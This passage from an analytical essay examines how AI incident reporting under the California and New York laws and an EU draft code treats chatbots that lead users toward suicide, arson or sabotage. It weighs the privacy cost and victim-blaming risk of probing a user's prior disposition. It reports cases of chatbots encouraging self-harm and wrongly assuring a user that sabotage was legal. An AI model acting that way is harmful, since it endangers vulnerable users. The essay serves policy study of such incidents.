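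A chatbot that talked one person into suicide or arson would apparently fall outside all four. Even for an incident that qualifies, the reporting form only has to cover the date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer could mention the user's earlier state in the description but doesn't have to.

New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definitions and four items as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the main difference in reporting is the deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Nobody can establish a user's disposition in 72 hours, so it is reasonable not to require it in the first report. But both laws let developers file amended reports, and questions about cause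 would fit there. Researchers would still see little of the answers, because both states exempt the reports from public-records requests and plan to publish only anonymised, aggregated information.

European rules have come closer to covering the AI's part. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, called for a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led "directly or indirectly" to a serious incident. That would include the chatbot's messages to Nadia, but not her text of 28 April.

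An incident database could record most of the missing information in four short fields: the date of the user's first contact with the chatbot, who first raised the act, what the chatbot did when the user hesitated, and any evidence that the user was already disposed to commit the act. The last field needs separate options for "none found" and "nobody looked", because otherwise badly investigated cases will look like induced harm.

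### The privacy cost

Looking for evidence that a person was already disposed to commit harm means reading their texts, searches and perhaps medical notes. These records also include friends and relatives who never agreed to an investigation. If users expect a company to read their private records after a crisis, some will stop confiding in anyone, which could make the next crisis worse.

An investigator can avoid much of this work by first asking whether she needs the subjective test. To find out whether a model's messages are dangerous, a developer can apply the objective test to the log and replay it, without learning anything about the user's past. The investigator needs evidence from outside the log only if she has to say what caused this particular harm. Even then, she can limit the search to this act or similar ones in the months before the user first contacted the model.

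Full access can also be limited to a few people. In the Mythos 5 investigation, AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers read the full transcripts and a larger group read versions with sensitive details removed. The same arrangement would suit a chat log, with the family or surviving user told who is reading it.

### Does asking about disposition blame the victim?

Many people will also dislike the subjective test because it could help companies defend themselves in court. A company facing a lawsuit has a strong incentive to search a dead teenager's history for signs that he was already suicidal, and OpenAI has made an argument of this kind about Adam Raine. An investigator who treats disposition as a proper question may make that strategy look scientific. The people with the most painful histories, whom a chatbot can most easily harm, would then get the least protection.

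A user's prior disposition bears on what caused a harm, and fault is a separate question. Nadia's text in April doesn't excuse a chatbot that wrongly told her sabotage was legal. If a user has told a chatbot about past suicide attempts, that history makes later encouragement worse, because the danger had already come up in the conversation. Evidence from before the user's first contact with the chatbot can also help a family, for instance when friends and a doctor all describe someone who had never shown any sign of wanting to die. And if nobody may ask about disposition, a developer can't tell whether its model is giving people new intentions or failing people who already had them.

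This reply is right in principle, but the worry about how companies will behave remains. They hold the logs and can pay for the search, and a dead user can't explain what he meant. An investigator should therefore finish the objective test and record the result before anyone opens the personal history, and publish that result whatever the history contains. She should not count a diagnosis in the history as a disposition.
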